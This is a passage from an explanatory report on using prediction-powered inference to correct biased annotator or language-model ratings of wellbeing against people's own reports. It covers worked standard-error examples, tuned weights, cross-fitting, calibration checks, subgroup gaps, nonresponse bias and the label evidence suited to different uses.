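variance of the gaps = 2.2² + 1.5² − 2 × correlation × 2.2 × 1.5

With a correlation of 0.69, the variance is 2.54 and the standard error is √(2.54 / 400 + 2.25 / 10,000), or 0.08. The 400 reports alone would have a standard error of 2.2 / √400 = 0.11. Adding the ratings gives about the same precision as 740 reports alone.

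The uncorrected average of 6.4 looks much more precise, with a standard error of only 0.015, but it is 0.7 points too high. Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same problem when they treated predictions as measurements. The confidence interval missed the true value in every real task they tried, including estimating deforestation and the share of galaxies with spiral arms.

In six of these tasks, the corrected method needed 15% to 60% fewer measurements to detect an effect than a method that used measurements alone. Outsiders' ratings of wellbeing may reduce the number by less, because strangers judge how someone's evening went less reliably than software recognises spiral galaxies.

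Poor ratings can even make the estimate worse. If the correlation is only 0.35, the variance of the gaps is 4.78, almost the same as the variance of the reports themselves. The simple method then gains nothing. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the ratings a weight, w:

estimate = average report + w × (average rating of all cases − average rating of the cases with reports)

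With w = 1 this is the simple method, and with w = 0 it ignores the ratings. The best weight for an average is:

w = covariance of ratings and reports / (variance of ratings × (1 + number of reports / number of ratings))

For a correlation of 0.35, w is about 0.49. If the 400 evenings have an average rating of 6.3 and an average report of 5.6, the simple estimate is 5.6 + 0.1 = 5.7, and the tuned estimate is 5.6 + 0.49 × 0.1, or about 5.65. Tuning cuts the variance by about 12% compared with using the reports alone.

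| Correlation between ratings and reports | Standard error, reports alone | Simple correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.110 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| 0.69 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 0.096 |
| 0.35 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
| 0.20 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.108 |

At the prices paid for CAREBench, 10,000 ratings would cost £16,800. At a correlation of 0.69, 340 extra reports would give the same precision for about £1,400. The method makes financial sense if the ratings already exist, if a language model can supply them cheaply, or if the builder needs them for other purposes.

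The same correction works for other statistics, such as the share of people having a bad time. Suppose 5% of all the evenings have ratings of 3 or below. Among the 400 evenings with self-reports, 4% have ratings that low, but 12% have self-reports that low. The corrected share is 5% + (12% − 4%) = 13%. A charity could use this correction to avoid undercounting bad evenings when ratings have too little spread.

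### What the correction gained in real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried both corrections on language models' answers to three survey questions about what people had eaten in a day, how their standard of living compared with their parents', and how well Supreme Court justices kept politics out of their decisions. The four models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier.

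Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on how the researchers produced the answers. With 100 human answers and the tuned correction, they were off by 3% to 5%. The average of 100 randomly chosen people's answers is also unbiased without a model, so this improvement alone doesn't show that the method is better than averaging the human answers.

It is fairer to judge the simulated answers by how much precision they added. With the tuned correction, they added as much as collecting 1% to 7% more human answers would have on average, and 14% more in the best case. The correlation of 0.35 in the example above gives a gain of about 13%. The simple correction was less precise than ignoring the model, a loss equivalent to discarding about a third or more of the human answers.

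A small sample can also pull a good estimate away from the truth. In the COVID-19 survey, the true average rating of the false claims was 2.04 on a four-point scale. One set of prompts produced an average of 1.77, and correcting it with the 74 people's answers gave 2.12, which was closer. Another set of prompts produced 2.02, and the correction moved it to 2.11, which was farther from the true average. The corrected estimates were all so similar that they probably reflect those 74 people's opinions more than the models' output.

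The correction fails if the builder measures the gap on the same reports that trained the model. A model that has memorised 400 reports makes no errors on them, so the estimated gap is zero, however wrong it is about everyone else. Choi and colleagues saw nearly this result with one of their fine-tuned models, whose estimated average for the false claims rose only from 1.57 to 1.58 after the correction.

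The builder can avoid this by training on some reports and correcting with others. Krsteski and colleagues advise using most of the reports for the correction when the goal is to estimate an average. With the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023), every report can serve both purposes. For example, a builder could divide 400 reports into five groups of 80, train a model on four groups and measure its errors on the fifth, then repeat this until each group has been held out once. Every report then contributes to the correction through a model that wasn't trained on it. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more powerful than reserving a fixed part of the reports for training.

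### Correcting an average doesn't correct each case

Subtracting 0.7 from every rating makes the average right to within about 0.08. But the correlation is 0.69, so a typical corrected score is still 1.6 points away from the person's report. Collecting more reports would make the average more precise without bringing individual scores much closer to the reports.

The correction makes scores less accurate for some people. If raters score 90% of situations 1 point too high but score the other 10%, which involve a chronic illness, 2 points too low, the average gap is still 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from every score leaves most scores only 0.3 points too high, but the scores for people with a chronic illness are then 2.7 points too low instead of 2.

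The builder can estimate a separate gap for each group, but a random 400 cases would include about 40 with a chronic illness. If the gaps within that group have a standard deviation of 1.6, the estimated gap has a standard error of 0.25. To estimate this group's gap as precisely as the overall gap, the builder would need about 400 reports from that group.

Telling a model who the person is may not be enough to remove such differences. When Li and colleagues added writers' demographic details to their language models' prompts, the models matched the writers' own emotion labels only marginally better. A model could benefit more from reports that show how the gap depends on the situation.

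### How high a correlation can be

Unreliable reports limit how well any estimator can appear to do. If reports contain random error, that error adds to their variance but has nothing to do with the estimator's predictions, so it lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = correlation with error-free reports × √reliability

If the reports have a reliability of 0.6, in the middle of the range for the two-week correlations described earlier, even perfect predictions of what people felt would correlate with their reports at only √0.6, or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.5 would therefore correspond to about 0.65 with error-free reports.

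The adjusted figure is only as accurate as the reliability estimate. The same result would be adjusted to 0.71 if reliability were 0.5, and to 0.60 if it were 0.7. A builder should publish the observed figure next to the adjusted one. The adjustment also doesn't remove report errors that depend on the situation.

The input also limits the correlation. In the earlier example, even a perfect estimator could reach only 0.71. If the reports also had a reliability of 0.6, the highest possible correlation would be 0.71 × 0.77, or 0.55. An estimator that reached 0.5 would then gain little from better training, and its builder should look for more informative inputs.

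Correlation doesn't show whether predictions are consistently too high or too low, so the builder has to check that separately. One way is to sort the held-back cases by predicted score, divide them into groups, and compare each group's average prediction with its average report. Averaging removes much of the random error in the reports. With 200 held-back reports in five groups of 40, each comparison would have a standard error of about 0.25 points, which is small enough to detect an error of 1 point but not one of 0.2 points.

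Even overall measures can give conflicting impressions. When Choi and colleagues added five people's answers to a prompt, the average distance between the predicted and actual distributions of discernment fell from 0.72 to 0.23, but the correlation for individuals rose only from 0.12 to 0.18. Someone who saw only the first result would think the problem was nearly solved, even though predictions for individuals were still poor.

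### New people, new situations and bad experiences

The test set should contain people who are not in the training data, so that the model can't score well by identifying a person and predicting their usual mood. Zhang and colleagues trained on five actors and tested on the sixth, repeating the process for each actor. Six people is still a small sample, and all of them were acting.

The model should be tested separately on situations that are missing from its training data. The builder can leave all reports about weddings, or all reports from one country, out of training and then measure how much larger the model's errors are on those reports. This test matters most for an agent, which may propose things that few people in the training data have done.

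Builders should also report errors separately for bad experiences, but even an estimator that predicts averages perfectly will have large errors for people who report very low numbers. If reports average 5.7 and follow a bell curve, a perfectly calibrated estimator whose scores have a correlation of 0.69 with the reports would give an average score of 3.9 to people who reported a 2.

Two other figures are more informative. The first is the average report among the cases the model scores lowest, which should match those scores. The second is the share of people with very low reports whom the model flags. A health service that wants to find people in distress should care most about the second, even if the model is well calibrated.

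A random sample of situations may contain few of the options that an agent picks, such as the surprise party. Raters are especially likely to have overrated those options, so the builder should also collect first-person reports on them.

Comparing groups of people also takes planning. Li and colleagues aimed for about ten authors in each of 18 combinations of age group, gender and race, and had trouble finding enough Asian participants aged 44 to 59. Even ten people per combination would give only a rough idea of how errors differ between groups.

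### Signs that an estimator is failing

Four results should make a builder doubt an estimator that otherwise seems accurate:

- **It does well only on pairs that raters agreed about.** The builder should also collect reports on situations that an agreement filter would remove. If people's reports for two situations are equally good on average, the model should give them similar scores instead of confidently preferring one.
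- **Its scores have too little spread.** Some compression is correct, so the builder should fit a line that predicts reports from scores. A slope of 1 is right. If reports have a standard deviation of 2.2, scores have one of 0.9 and the correlation is 0.69, the slope is 1.7, so the model understates the differences between situations.
- **The gap between scores and reports varies by group.** With 40 reports from each of two groups and gaps that have a standard deviation of 1.6, the difference between the groups' average gaps has a standard error of about 0.36. A difference of 0.3 could easily be chance, but one of 3 points could not.
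- **People who report differ from those who decline.** The correction assumes that the cases with reports are like all the others.

The last problem can cause a large error that the standard error doesn't reflect. Suppose the builder asks 1,000 people, and the 400 who answer have an average gap of 0.7, while the other 600 would have had an average gap of 1.2. The correct average is then 5.4, so the estimate of 5.7 is too high by 0.3, more than three times its standard error.

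Every case has an annotator rating, so the builder can at least compare the ratings for people who gave a report with the ratings for people who declined. If the two groups were in different kinds of situation, reweighting can help. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show how to reweight when the mix of cases differs in a known way. Reweighting works only if people who reported had the same average gap between rating and report as people in similar situations who declined would have had.

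To check this, the builder can offer a one-question version of the survey to the people who declined. Some may answer it, as happened with the short questionnaire in the dialysis study. If their answers are much lower than those of the original respondents, the original sample overstated wellbeing.

### Labels needed for different uses

These are the least demanding kinds of evidence that could support each use. An agent that makes serious or irreversible decisions needs more.

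| Intended use | Least label evidence |
|---|---|
| Ranking small variations of an everyday situation | Third-party ratings, checked against a few hundred reports |
| Recommending videos by how viewers will feel | Own-reaction ratings from a random sample of the service's users |
| Estimating the average wellbeing of a population | Reports from a random sample; ratings can add precision |
| Comparing groups or places | Reports from a random sample within each group or place |
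| Choosing the best of many options | Reports on a random sample and on the options with the highest scores |
| Predicting one person's experience | Repeated reports from that person, with some held back for testing |
| Estimating the wellbeing of people who can't report | Ratings from several people who know them, tested on similar people who can report |
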